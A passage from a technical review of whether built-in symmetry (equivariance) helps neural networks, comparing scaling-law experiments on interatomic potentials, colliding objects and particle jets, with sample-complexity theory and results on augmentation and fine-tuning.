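Large networks usually respect symmetries better than small ones, and researchers first noticed this in image recognition. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues examined 410 trained image classifiers in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022). The Lie derivative measures how fast a network's output departs from the correct behaviour as the input starts to shift or rotate. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image in order to respect shifts, but at equal accuracy they were no more equivariant than transformers without this design. In both families, larger and more accurate models had smaller equivariance errors. Adding parameters or data, or improving the training recipe, reduced the error more than architectural changes designed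 to reduce it.

One reason is that the shift symmetry built into convolutional networks is only approximate. Their layers can create detail too fine for the pixel grid. This appears as false coarse detail, which moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts. The result therefore partly reflects imperfect built-in symmetry, so it applies only loosely to potentials whose symmetry holds to numerical precision.

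Gruver and colleagues also found limits to learned symmetry. The error was larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images unlike anything in the training data. On handwritten digits rotated by random angles, a large pretrained transformer misclassified 1.14%, which was better than several networks with built-in rotation symmetry but worse than the best such network, which misclassified 0.68%.

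Abbott and colleagues trained PET models with 2.8 to 64.9 million parameters on several properties of molecules. They split the total error into the error of the prediction averaged over rotations and reflections, and the equivariance error. With few exceptions, both fell as the models grew. The equivariance error was a small part of the total for dipoles, polarizabilities (how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons) and the magnetic shielding of nuclei, which involve tensor orders up to 2.

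For the electron density's components of order 3 and 4, by contrast, the equivariance error fell three- to fourfold between the smallest and the largest model, but the averaged error fell almost as much. The equivariance error stayed at least half as large as the averaged error, so it was at least a fifth of the total squared error. When Abbott and colleagues calculated dipoles from the predicted densities, the dipoles from more accurate models varied less with orientation in absolute terms, but this variation made up a larger share of the remaining error. Increasing model size therefore reduces equivariance error but does not necessarily make it negligible.

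### From a small equivariance error to the value of built-in symmetry

The results of Shen and colleagues suggest an argument against building symmetry in. If equivariance error is 2% of the loss, perfect symmetry can remove only that 2%. With a scaling exponent of 0.25, an unconstrained model would achieve the same reduction with about 8% more compute (1/0.98⁴ ≈ 1.08). Equivariant layers often need several times as much compute, so building in symmetry would use more compute than it saves. Shen and colleagues treat equivariance error's share of the loss as an estimate of how much a symmetric architecture would reduce the loss if it were equally fast and easy to train.

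The split, however, compares a trained network with its own average over rotations, not with a network that had the symmetry from the start. Suppose an unconstrained model has a loss of 1.00, of which 0.02 is equivariance error. An equivariant model trained with the same compute might reach 0.60 because it learned the chemistry faster, or 1.30 because its restricted layers were harder to train, and the measured 2% is compatible with either outcome.

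In partial reply, Shen and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a small equivariance error makes each training step nearly the same as one that improves the averaged prediction alone. In their experiments, the error correlated with the difference between these steps, strongly in EScAIP and weakly to strongly in Proteína, depending on the noise level. They note that their mathematical bound on this difference can be weak. Even if the steps matched perfectly, they would still update an unconstrained network, which may represent the same chemistry less efficiently than an equivariant one.

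A network can have a small equivariance error without having learned its task. In an extreme case, Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict only the order-8 part of molecules' electron density. Its equivariance error fell steadily, but only because the network had learned to predict zero, which is perfectly equivariant and useless. After 2,000 passes, its error on the target had not improved. When they replaced the input distances and vectors with spherical harmonics up to order 4 or 8, a richer directional input much like what equivariant models use, the same network learned the task with its transformer still unconstrained. Such failures may be rare in practice, since Abbott and colleagues found that the richer input made little difference when the target included all the lower orders.

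Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested the argument more directly on interatomic potentials. They averaged an unconstrained model's predictions over several rotations, which removes most of the equivariance error. Averaging lowered the prediction error only by a constant factor, and the benefit levelled off after a few rotations. Neither averaging nor a training penalty for broken symmetry made the error fall faster with compute. The equivariant models' error did fall faster, so on this evidence their advantage lies mostly in the error that remains after averaging.

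Symmetry may not fully explain that advantage. The best equivariant model in the comparison also used high-order directional features, while the unconstrained one was a plain network that received relative positions and got worse with more layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh find the size of the effect surprising, because a molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates and its orientation accounts for only three of them.

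Brehmer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing a standard transformer with GATr, which has a similar design. With enough passes through the data, augmentation largely closed the gap between the two models in how many examples they needed. GATr still had lower error at every compute budget they tested, measured in FLOPs.

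## Experiments that measure the gap as compute grows

GATr had a lower error than the plain transformer at every compute budget that Brehmer and colleagues tried, but such a lead could widen, hold or disappear at larger budgets. To find out which, researchers train each kind of model at many sizes and for many lengths of time, fit scaling laws to the results and compare the exponents. Brehmer and colleagues measured a roughly constant lead for colliding objects, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured a growing one for interatomic potentials. Both groups used much the same method, so readers can trace their disagreement to particular numbers.

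### How model size and training data combine into compute

A laboratory can spend extra compute on a larger model or on longer training. Both groups fitted the error as the sum of two power laws,

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A token is one unit of input: a triangle on an object's surface in the collision experiments, and an atom in the experiments on potentials. The first term is the error that remains because the model is too small, and the second is the error that remains because it has trained too little. In the main experiments fresh data were plentiful, so D measures the length of training and the amount of data at once.

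Compute is roughly C = ξND, where ξ is the number of operations per parameter and token. On a fixed budget, doubling the model therefore halves the training. At the best split, moving a little compute from one side to the other no longer lowers the error. Setting the derivative of L to zero at fixed C gives

αA / N^α = βB / D^β,

so the two kinds of error stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows. It follows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), the best number of tokens grows as C^(α/(α+β)), and the error falls as 1/C^g with

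1/g = 1/α + 1/β.

The compute exponent g is therefore always smaller than both α and β, and the smaller of the two limits it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, g is 0.2, and doubling α would raise g only to 0.22.

### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. Each network receives the surfaces of all the objects at two successive moments, as about 5,500 triangles on average, and predicts the position of every corner at the next moment. The loss is the squared error of these predictions. The task suits the question because its symmetry is exact, a simulator can easily produce more data, and a large model can do many times better than a small one. Both networks have two built-in aids. Half of their attention heads attend only to triangles of the same object, and they output one shift and one rotation per object,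 which keeps the objects rigid.

At budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, Brehmer and colleagues tried several splits between model size and training length. They then fitted the two-term law to each architecture, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Plain transformer | GATr |
|---|---|---|
| Model-size exponent α | 0.909 (0.832–1.03) | 0.348 (0.293–0.417) |
| Data exponent β | 0.379 (0.256–0.404) | 0.734 (0.689–0.747) |
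| Compute exponent g | 0.268 (0.213–0.284) | 0.236 (0.212–0.267) |
| Prefactor F | 1.03 | 0.14 |

The intervals for g overlap, so the results are compatible with equal exponents. With the central values, the ratio of the transformer's error to GATr's is 7.4/C^0.032, which falls from about 2.3 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to 1.8 at 10¹⁹. The loss is a squared error, so the transformer's typical miss is only about 1.5 times GATr's at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 1.3 times at 10¹⁹. To match GATr's error, the transformer needs about 21 times the compute when GATr is trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and about 9 times when GATr is trained with 10¹⁹.

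These FLOP counts are idealised. They include only the large linear layers, at 6 operations per parameter and token for the transformer and about 61 for GATr, which uses each parameter several times. The number of counted FLOPs the hardware completed per second varied by a factor of 100 across the runs and was highest for large models and for plain transformers. Models with equal counts could differ tenfold in training time, so a ninefold advantage in counted FLOPs might disappear on real chips. Brehmer and colleagues defend the count as the best available guide to what well-optimised code could achieve, but they leave open which architecture is more efficient in practice.

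The best way to use the compute also differs. The fitted laws imply that when compute grows a thousandfold, the best transformer becomes about 8 times larger and trains on 130 times as many tokens, while the best GATr becomes about 110 times larger and trains on only 9 times as many. By the same laws, the best GATr has about 4,000 parameters at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, against 250,000 for the transformer, and about 400,000 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, against 1.9 million.

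Brehmer and colleagues suggest that GATr can represent free flight and gravity with very few parameters because its geometric products express them directly. Detecting exactly where and when two objects touch takes many more parameters, including those for ordinary scalar features like the transformer's. They also consider less interesting explanations, such as better starting values for the transformer, which is the more mature design.

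### Forces in molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four networks, each for one pass over 34 million neutral molecules (about 920 million atoms) from OMol25, a public collection of DFT calculations. To save compute, the networks predicted forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy. They widened each network in steps until it filled the 40 gigabytes of memory on a single GPU. In the table, C is compute in PFLOPs (10¹⁵ operations) and H is GPU-hours.

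| Network | Built-in geometry | Largest size (million parameters) | α | β | Error by FLOPs | Error by GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None for rotation | 79 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.928/C^0.142 | 0.75/H^0.21 |
| EGNN | Vectors | 63 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.775/C^0.173 | 0.69/H^0.27 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 8.3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.488/C^0.255 | 0.36/H^0.33 |
| eSEN | Tensor order 4 | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.703/C^0.403 | 0.36/H^0.45 |

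For the last two columns, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh took the lowest error any run had reached at each budget, including runs still in progress, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. Calculating g from α and β instead gives almost the same exponents: 0.146, 0.195, 0.256 and 0.392.

The unconstrained network's error is 1.32 × C^0.261 times eSEN's, where C is training compute in PFLOPs. The ratio is about 1.3 at 1 PFLOP and 8 at 1,000 PFLOPs, which is slightly beyond the largest runs (about 510 PFLOPs for the unconstrained network and 770 for eSEN). By these fits, the unconstrained network would need nearly 5,000 PFLOPs to match an eSEN trained with 10. However, GemNet-OC, a simpler design, has a lower error than eSEN below about 12 PFLOPs.

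The trend is much the same when compute is measured in time instead of operations. The ratio rises from 2.1 at one GPU-hour to 6.3 at 100, so eSEN's less efficient use of the chip does not remove the trend. The collision experiments had left this question open, and these results answer it at least for these four networks and this code.

For all four networks, α and β are close to each other, so model size and data should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. With 1,000 times the compute, the model should be about 30 times larger and train on about 30 times as many atoms. This rule does not always hold, even for one architecture. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that in experiments for UMA, which used the same eSEN design on a mixture of molecules and materials, the best results came from growing model size faster than data.

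An extra loss term on rotated copies barely changed the unconstrained network's compute exponent g, which was 0.147 with the term and 0.142 without it. The term raised β from 0.31 to 0.40 but lowered α from 0.28 to 0.25. It also raised the prefactor by 27%, from 0.93 to 1.18. The extra compute alone accounts for that increase, because using six times the compute on each molecule raises the error at a given budget by a factor of 6^0.142, or about 1.29. When new molecules are plentiful, computing on rotated copies of old ones seems to bring no net gain.

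Neutral molecules are fairly uniform, and a more varied dataset might have favoured the unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh checked this by retraining that network and eSEN on 4 million molecules that included electrolytes, metal complexes and biomolecules. The exponents can change with the data, but the difference between them remained large. It also remained when the networks trained for many passes on a small part of the original dataset.

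### Where the two studies part

The amount of compute does not explain the disagreement, since both groups tested budgets between 10¹⁶ and nearly 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The data exponents do not explain it either. In both cases the equivariant model's β was about twice as large as the unconstrained model's: 0.73 against 0.38 for collisions, and 0.75 against 0.31 for molecules. (The loss functions differ, so only comparisons within each study are safe.)

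However, the network with built-in symmetry has the smaller model-size exponent α for collisions (0.35 for GATr, 0.91 for the transformer) and the larger one for molecules (0.82 for eSEN, 0.28 for the unconstrained network). If GATr had improved with size as quickly as eSEN does, its compute exponent would have been 0.39 instead of 0.24, and Brehmer and colleagues would have measured a growing gap too. In these experiments, whether symmetry matters more as compute grows therefore depends on which kind of network makes better use of additional parameters.

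One reason for the low value of 0.28 is that the unconstrained network is a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh kept it at five layers and made it wider because extra layers made it worse, while EGNN and eSEN had twelve layers. The two researchers also tried a plain transformer, but its error stopped improving early in training. It took raw coordinates as input and had neither translation symmetry nor any preference for nearby atoms, so it was much cruder than the unconstrained potentials that chemists use.

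The comparison omits those potentials. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* reports that they can match the best equivariant ones in accuracy and speed after training on large datasets, and that using less compute per pass largely makes up for the extra passes they need. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out denoising pre-training, in which a network first learns to remove noise from structures, and which the unconstrained potential Orb uses. Ablation experiments on another unconstrained potential, AllScAIP, suggest the opposite of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's result.

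A better baseline might narrow the gap without closing it. Suppose the unconstrained network improved with size as quickly as eSEN but kept its data exponent of 0.31. Its compute exponent would rise from about 0.15 to 0.23, still well below eSEN's 0.39. A thousandfold increase in compute would then widen the ratio of errors by a factor of about 3 instead of 6. This is only a guide, because an attention-based network could also have a different data exponent.

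The equivariant models pose a different problem because they differ in more than their symmetry. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotation symmetry by design, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. The exponent for EGNN, the simplest of the three, differs by only 0.03 from that of the unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that lowering eSEN's tensor order from 4 to 2, which leaves its symmetry unchanged, changes the fit from 0.70/C^0.40 to 0.51/C^0.35. On those two fits, the order-2 version has the lower error up to several hundred PFLOPs, close to the top of the tested range.

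Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, found something similar in two networks that predict how metals respond to light. Both are rotation-invariant, but only one uses the angles between bonds. When Großmann and colleagues varied data and model size together, the exponent for large datasets was 0.46 with angles and 0.37 without them. Much of what Ngo and Ravanbakhsh attribute to symmetry may therefore come from detailed directional features. An equivariant design is a convenient way to supply such features, but Domina and colleagues instead gave PET spherical harmonics as inputs and left its transformer unconstrained.

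In their review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) note that the efficiency gains of equivariant networks often disappear when one controls for the parameters that equivariance adds. This objection does not apply well here, because eSEN reached its lower errors with at most 3.7 million parameters, while the unconstrained network had 79 million. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tuned the learning rate and batch size of the other three networks but took eSEN's settings from earlier papers, which, if anything, put eSEN at a disadvantage.

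Its small size is more of a concern. Kavanagh and colleagues have since trained a NequIP model with 32 million parameters, almost nine times the size of the largest eSEN here, and these experiments don't show whether α stays at 0.82 at that size. Creed and colleagues consider robust scaling laws for interatomic potentials under-explored in general.

### A comparison from particle physics

A third controlled comparison involves jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists want to know which kind of particle started each jet. The relevant symmetry is Lorentz symmetry, the symmetry of special relativity, which combines rotations with changes of velocity. The beam and the detector break this symmetry, so even a network with it built in has to learn the exceptions.

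*Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (Favaro, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain transformer with several symmetry-aware ones on this task, including L-GATr-slim, a trimmed relative of GATr adapted to Lorentz symmetry. At each size, the networks had almost the same number of parameters. All of them trained for a million steps on each of three datasets of around 100 million jets, and only the model size varied. The fitted law was L = L∞ + B/N^β, where β is now the exponent for model size and the floor L∞ is the error that an infinitely large model would reach with the same data and training.

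| Dataset | Floor, plain transformer | Floor, L-GATr-slim | Exponent, plain transformer | Exponent, L-GATr-slim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLASTop (top-quark jets) | 0.2335 | 0.2196 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| JetClass (ten kinds of jet) | 0.4030 | 0.3706 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| JetSet (jets sorted by type of quark) | 0.4203 | 0.4198 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

L-GATr-slim's floor is 6% lower on ATLASTop and 8% lower on JetClass, but almost the same on JetSet. Favaro and colleagues attribute the exception to the inputs. In JetSet the most useful information is how far each particle's track passes from the collision point, which the networks treat as a plain number that the symmetry does not affect. The other two datasets depend more on the particles' momenta. How much built-in symmetry helps therefore depends on how much of the useful information is in quantities that the symmetry affects.

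The exponents do not rise with symmetry. On JetClass the plain transformer has the largest exponent because it levels off quickly at a worse floor. The two earlier studies both set the floor to zero, and fitting a law without a floor to a curve that is levelling off gives a small exponent. This could partly explain the unconstrained network's exponent of 0.142, although Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found floors close to zero for all four networks when they included a floor in the two-term fit.

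Favaro and colleagues optimized all the code extensively before comparing how much compute the networks needed. Training on JetClass then took 9 hours for a plain transformer, 16 for L-GATr-slim and 57 for the faster version of the full L-GATr. On ATLASTop and JetClass, L-GATr-slim had the lowest error for a given number of FLOPs. When the networks were compared by processing time on an ordinary CPU, the plain transformer was best up to about 1 millisecond per jet, and L-GATr-slim was best above that. The network with built-in symmetry therefore did better when more compute was available, which is the reverse of what one would expect from Sutton's lesson, although this compute was for running the model, not training it.

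All three groups tested networks that predict a single answer, whether positions, forces or a class of jet. Diffusion models and their relatives are a separate case. Shen and colleagues studied one, Proteína, but did not train an equivariant counterpart at several compute budgets.

### Extending the lines

If the trend in the collision result continued, the two networks would perform equally well at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, 100 million times the largest budget tested. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly what the largest language models used when Brehmer and colleagues wrote, the ratio would be down to 1.2. But the trend depends on a difference of 0.032 between two exponents whose confidence intervals overlap. The true difference could be zero, or it could have the opposite sign, in which case the gap would slowly grow. The fit also underestimates the error of the largest GATr models, which matter most for extrapolation.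 Brehmer and colleagues saw no break in the power law but make no claims beyond 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

In the molecular study, extending the fitted lines to a million PFLOPs (10²¹ operations) gives a ratio of about 49. The confidence intervals are narrow, at 0.401 to 0.406 for eSEN's exponent, but they probably understate the uncertainty because many of the fitted points come from different moments in the same training runs and so are not independent. The two-term fit gives wider intervals, 0.342 to 0.451 for eSEN and 0.142 to 0.159 for the unconstrained network. Within those intervals, with the prefactors held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere from about 17 to 100.

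The projected gap also depends on whether the error has a floor. DFT labels contain small numerical errors, so the real error cannot fall forever. At a million PFLOPs, the fits give errors of 0.130 for the unconstrained network and 0.0027 for eSEN, a ratio of 49. Adding a floor of 0.01 to both errors would reduce the ratio to 11. A floor that small would be hard to notice in the largest eSEN run, which reached an error of about 0.05.

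Power laws can also steepen as data grows. Großmann and colleagues trained their networks on between 2,500 and 160,000 metals. For a network of about 10 million parameters, the data exponent rose from 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42 at a breakpoint of roughly 27,000 to 52,000 metals. Ten times as much data lowers the error by about 30% below the breakpoint and by about 60% above it, so a line fitted only to the small datasets would have badly underestimated the value of the large ones. As model size grew, the error followed a power law up to about 5 million parameters and then levelled off. Both bends appeared in networks with the same built-in symmetry, so a slope measured over a limited range may not hold beyond it, for models with or without built-in symmetry.

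The available data also limit how far the molecular result can be extended. The two-term law predicts that the best eSEN run at a million PFLOPs would train on about 37 billion atoms, or about 1.4 billion molecules of the dataset's average size. The full OMol25 collection has about 100 million molecules, so a laboratory would have to run more than ten times as many DFT calculations or train on the same molecules repeatedly.

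## What changes when data are scarce

Few laboratories have a dataset like OMol25. A group that studies a single catalyst may be able to run a few hundred DFT calculations, or a few dozen with a more accurate method. An early argument for equivariant potentials was that they need fewer such calculations. The paper that introduced NequIP has "data-efficient" in its title, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh recount that by 2022 NequIP's developers had shown that how fast error falls with more training data depends on the architecture. Datasets have since grown enormously, but the argument still applies wherever labels are hard to obtain.

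### How a symmetry saves examples

If a model has rotation symmetry built in, one labelled example of a molecule also teaches it the forces on that molecule in every other orientation. A model without the symmetry needs more examples to learn the same thing. Researchers long relied on this intuition without proof that built-in symmetry lowers the error on typical problems. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) gave the first such proof, for linear models.

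To illustrate their formula, suppose an atom sits on a spring that pulls equally in all directions, and a researcher fits a linear map from the three components of its displacement to the three components of the force. A general map has nine coefficients, but a map that respects every rotation can only multiply the displacement by a single number, the spring constant. If the displacements follow a standard normal distribution and each force component carries noise of variance σ², the ordinary fit to n examples (more than four) has an expected squared error of 9σ²/(n − 4) beyond the noise. Making the fitted map equivariant removes 8σ²/(n − 4) of that error. With 20 examples the error drops from 0.56σ² to 0.06σ², and with 200 it drops from 0.046σ² to 0.005σ². The error falls by a factor of nine at any sample size, but the absolute reduction shrinks as data accumulate.

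For functions that are not linear, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, analysed a method that predicts from an input's similarity to each training example and penalizes rough functions. Neural networks behave like this method only in certain regimes, so the result is a guide to them and no more. The squared error falls in proportion to

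(V / n)^(s / (s + d/2)),

where n is the number of examples and s measures the smoothness of the true function. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of inputs after merging all symmetric copies of an input into one point. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate for such functions.

A finite group divides V by the number of its elements and leaves d unchanged, so each data point counts as that many data points. For example, any function on a circle is a sum of sine and cosine waves. If the function has the same value at each point as at its mirror image, half of the waves drop out, and the same data have to determine only half as many coefficients. By this reasoning, the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself are worth up to 24 times the data. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that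 there is always some gain, but that it approaches the full group size only as the dataset grows.

Rotations by arbitrary angles form a continuous group, and treating rotated copies as the same lowers the dimension d. For example, a function on a plane that rotation leaves unchanged depends only on the distance from the centre, one number instead of two. For m atoms, Tahmasebi and Jegelka count a drop from 3m dimensions to 3m − 6, three for shifts and three for rotations. Permutations form a finite group, so they leave d unchanged and multiply the effective number of examples by m!. Because only d appears in the exponent, only a continuous symmetry makes the ratio of the error without symmetry to the error with it grow with the amount of data.

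The ratio of errors grows faster with data for small molecules than for large ones. When s equals the number of coordinates, building in rotation alone raises the exponent from 0.667 to 0.75 for water, which has nine coordinates, and a thousandfold increase in data widens the ratio by a factor of 1.8. For a molecule of 20 atoms, the exponent rises only to 0.678, and the same increase in data widens the ratio by 8%.

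These results compare a symmetric model with one trained without built-in symmetry or augmentation. For the kernel method with a finite group, augmentation recovers the whole benefit of built-in symmetry if training includes every transformed copy of every example and the roughness penalty treats all orientations alike. The loss and the penalty are both convex, so averaging a predictor over the group can't raise either, and the best predictor is therefore symmetric. A symmetric predictor has the same loss on the copies as on the originals, so the fit is identical to one with the symmetry built in. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so for networks this argument is a reason to expect augmentation to save labels but not a guarantee.

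### Predicted and measured exponents

The measured gap between architectures is much larger than predicted by the simple theory of scaling exponents in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020). If we cut a d-dimensional space into N small cubes and fit a linear function in each, the side of a cube shrinks as 1/N^(1/d), the error inside it as the square of the side, and the squared error as the fourth power, so the loss falls as 1/N^(4/d). Sharma and Kaplan take N to be the number of parameters and d to be the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions of variation in the data that matter for the task.

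If d were the full number of coordinates, a molecule of 20 atoms would give an exponent of 4/60, or 0.067. Removing the three dimensions of rotation would raise it to 4/57, or 0.070. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used an unsquared force error, for which the same argument gives 2/d, half of each value. The exponents they measured were much larger, ranging from 0.28 for the unconstrained network to 0.82 for eSEN with model size, and from 0.31 to 0.75 with data.

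The theory can accommodate the high values, because 4/d is a lower bound and the intrinsic dimension may be far below 60. The force on an atom depends mostly on its neighbours, and Sharma and Kaplan found that when a target is a sum of separate parts, only the dimension of the largest part counts. The unconstrained network's exponent implies a dimension of 2/0.28, or about 7. Subtracting three for rotation leaves about 4, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.48. This is close to the measured values for EGNN (0.39) and GemNet-OC (0.52) but well below eSEN's 0.82. All three networks have the same rotation symmetry, so counting dimensions can't explain why their exponents differ.

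The measured data exponents are hard to compare across studies. According to *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026), some researchers count structures and others count atoms, and most do not examine how the choice of training structures or test set affects the result.

### Small datasets, many passes

The most direct way to test the effect of scarce data is to hold compute fixed and shrink the dataset. Brehmer and colleagues did this with 10¹⁸ FLOPs per run, training a plain transformer, the same transformer with data augmentation, and GATr. The networks made one pass through the largest dataset, which had 200 billion tokens. The smallest had 2 million tokens, or about 370 training examples, and the networks made hundreds of thousands of passes through it.

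Without augmentation, the transformer fell further behind GATr as the dataset shrank. With augmentation, it matched GATr on small datasets that it trained on thousands of times. On the largest dataset, augmentation made no difference and GATr kept its lead. So with augmentation, built-in symmetry helped most when data were plentiful, contrary to the usual expectation. A plausible reason is that on a small dataset, both networks have time to learn what the few scenes contain, and the transformer can also learn the symmetry. When every example is new, compute limits performance, and GATr uses it more efficiently.

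The transformer had a somewhat easier symmetry to learn than a molecular model would. It did not receive the direction of gravity as an input, so the augmentation used only horizontal shifts and rotations about the vertical axis. Brehmer and colleagues found no scaling law that described these runs well, so they give no exponent for the amount of distinct data.

The corresponding experiment on molecules had a different outcome. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh made 100 passes over 1% of their molecules, eSEN and the augmented unconstrained network both followed the same scaling laws as in single-pass training, so the gap between them kept growing with compute. But because those scaling laws held, the 1%, about 340,000 molecules, was still enough data. The growing gap is the same compute effect as in the single-pass runs, so we can learn little from it about truly scarce data. Brehmer and colleagues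 repeated their smallest dataset thousands of times more often.

An unconstrained network can also learn the symmetry through a more demanding training objective than augmentation. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, trained a plain transformer with a method they call TransIP. A small second network receives a rotation together with the transformer's internal representation of a molecule, and it has to predict the representation of the rotated molecule. An extra loss term penalizes the difference, which pushes the transformer to represent rotated molecules in a predictable way. Elhag and colleagues compared this with ordinary augmentation on molecules from OMol25, training for five passes in each case:

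| Parameters | Training molecules | Force error with augmentation (meV/Å) | Force error with TransIP (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1 million | 600 | 255 |
| 14 million | 4 million | 180 | 147 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 368 | 74 |
| 302 million | 4 million | 485 | 58 |

For the smallest network, the advantage of the learned objective shrank from a factor of 2.4 to 1.2 as the data quadrupled, and the two methods ended with almost the same energy error. This fits the idea that a symmetry prior makes up for missing data. However, every run made five passes over its data, so the runs with fewer molecules also got less training, and these results don't show whether the cause was a shortage of data or of compute.

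Among the larger networks, those trained with the learned objective did far better than the augmented ones even with 4 million molecules. But the augmented networks got worse as they grew, which suggests that they were undertrained or poorly tuned, so the comparison probably overstates TransIP's advantage. Elhag and colleagues later trained their own models for 80 passes through the data and added features based on the distances between atoms. The smallest model's error fell from 147 to 32 meV/Å, a sign that the short runs were far from finished. The largest reached 14.7, compared with 11.1 to 13.0 for the small eSEN models they list as references and 6.8 for a medium one. The largest TransIP model was faster, though, processing about 25,000 atoms per second against 15,000 for a small eSEN.

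### Too few orientations or too few molecules

A dataset can have too few orientations, too few distinct molecules, or both. Augmentation fixes a shortage of orientations without new DFT calculations, because the rotated labels can be computed with simple arithmetic. Neither augmentation nor an equivariant design can supply information about a kind of bond that the dataset barely contains, because both only extend each label to other orientations of the same arrangement of atoms.

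Abbott and colleagues found a case in which the two shortages look alike. They trained the unconstrained model PET on 1.66 million molecular geometries and used it to predict the infrared and Raman spectra of 7,184 other molecules. Its average score was above 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement with DFT, and a published equivariant MACE model scored about the same. PET's few failures mostly involved rare chemistry. For example, four test molecules had a phosphorus atom bonded to three aromatic rings, but the training data contained only one such molecule.

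The poorly predicted spectra also changed much more with the molecule's orientation than the good ones did, so broken symmetry was a possible cause. To check, Abbott and colleagues predicted each of these spectra in 24 random orientations and averaged the results. Averaging appreciably improved the spectrum of only one molecule, raising its score from 0.89 to 0.96. The score for another, 2,3,5,6-tetrafluoroaniline, ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on orientation, yet averaging brought its spectrum no closer to the DFT result. They conclude that the broken symmetry is probably a symptom of unfamiliar chemistry, and that the poor predictions come from gaps in the training set.

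More orientations would not have fixed PET's failures, though a network with the symmetry built in from the start might have handled the rare molecules better.

The model's estimated uncertainty is high when its internal features for a molecule point in directions that the training data rarely cover. The 5% of molecules with the highest estimates included 29 of the 32 worst-predicted infrared spectra and 24 of the 29 worst-predicted Raman spectra. A laboratory could use such an estimate to decide which new molecules to label.

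### Substitutes for labels

Denoising pre-training, which Orb uses, is one way to learn about more molecules without more labels. If the original structure was stable, forces pull the atoms displaced by the noise back towards their old positions, so removing the noise resembles predicting forces but needs no quantum calculation.

*Self-Conditioned Denoising for Atomistic Representation Learning* (2026) reports that large potentials, unlike language models, mostly pre-train on computed energies and forces, and that label-free methods from other fields have been hard to adapt to atoms in space. Its method first condenses the clean structure into a rotation-invariant summary, then gives the network that summary while it denoises a corrupted copy. Symmetry therefore has a role in this form of pre-training too.

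Laboratories more commonly fine-tune a model that someone else has trained on millions of structures, continuing the training on their own small set. *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy* (2025) reports results for five potentials, including the equivariant MACE and the unconstrained Orb, on seven compounds. The fine-tuning data came from short simulations with forces from quantum calculations. Force errors fell by a factor of 5 to 15, energy errors fell by two to four orders of magnitude, and the differences between architectures largely disappeared. However, the structures in a short simulation of one compound closely resemble each other, so this may be an easy test for any good model.

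Abbott and colleagues tried a larger jump, pre-training PET to predict the electron densities of small organic molecules and then fine-tuning it on pairs of amino-acid side chains, about a fifth of which carry an electric charge. The new labels also came from a different version of DFT. They compared PET with published predictions from a kernel method with built-in rotation symmetry, trained on 2,000 of these pairs. The fine-tuned PET was more accurate on every measure after training on 100 pairs, with another 100 used to decide when to stop. The same network trained from random weights needed around 300 pairs to beat the kernel method, so it did not need more data despite having no built-in symmetry. However, the kernel method is older and much less flexible, and an equivariant network fine-tuned in the same way would have been a stricter comparison.

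Fine-tuning also worked for labels from coupled-cluster theory, a quantum method that is usually more accurate than DFT but needs much more computation. Fine-tuning on ten molecules, with 80 more used to decide when to stop, brought PET's error in the density below that of B3LYP, a widely used version of DFT. Using a few hundred made it five times smaller. Training minimized this measure of error, but two others, including error in the dipole moment, improved only to about B3LYP's level.

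Fine-tuning probably makes the base model's symmetry prior less important for the small dataset, because the base model has already learned how forces and densities rotate. The prior still affects how much compute it takes to train the base model, a stage where labels are plentiful and compute is the limit. Kavanagh and colleagues, who work on NequIP, now describe very large datasets as a setting where data efficiency matters less.

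Learned symmetry could also wear off during fine-tuning, much as it did late in training when Shen and colleagues trained EScAIP from scratch on very few examples. An unconstrained model therefore needs continued augmentation and a check on when to stop training, whereas an equivariant model cannot lose its symmetry. Fine-tuning also requires a large dataset on a related problem for pretraining. Without one, a laboratory has to train from scratch on its own labels, which is when the savings from a symmetry prior, whether from the architecture or from augmentation, are most useful.

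## Protein structure prediction

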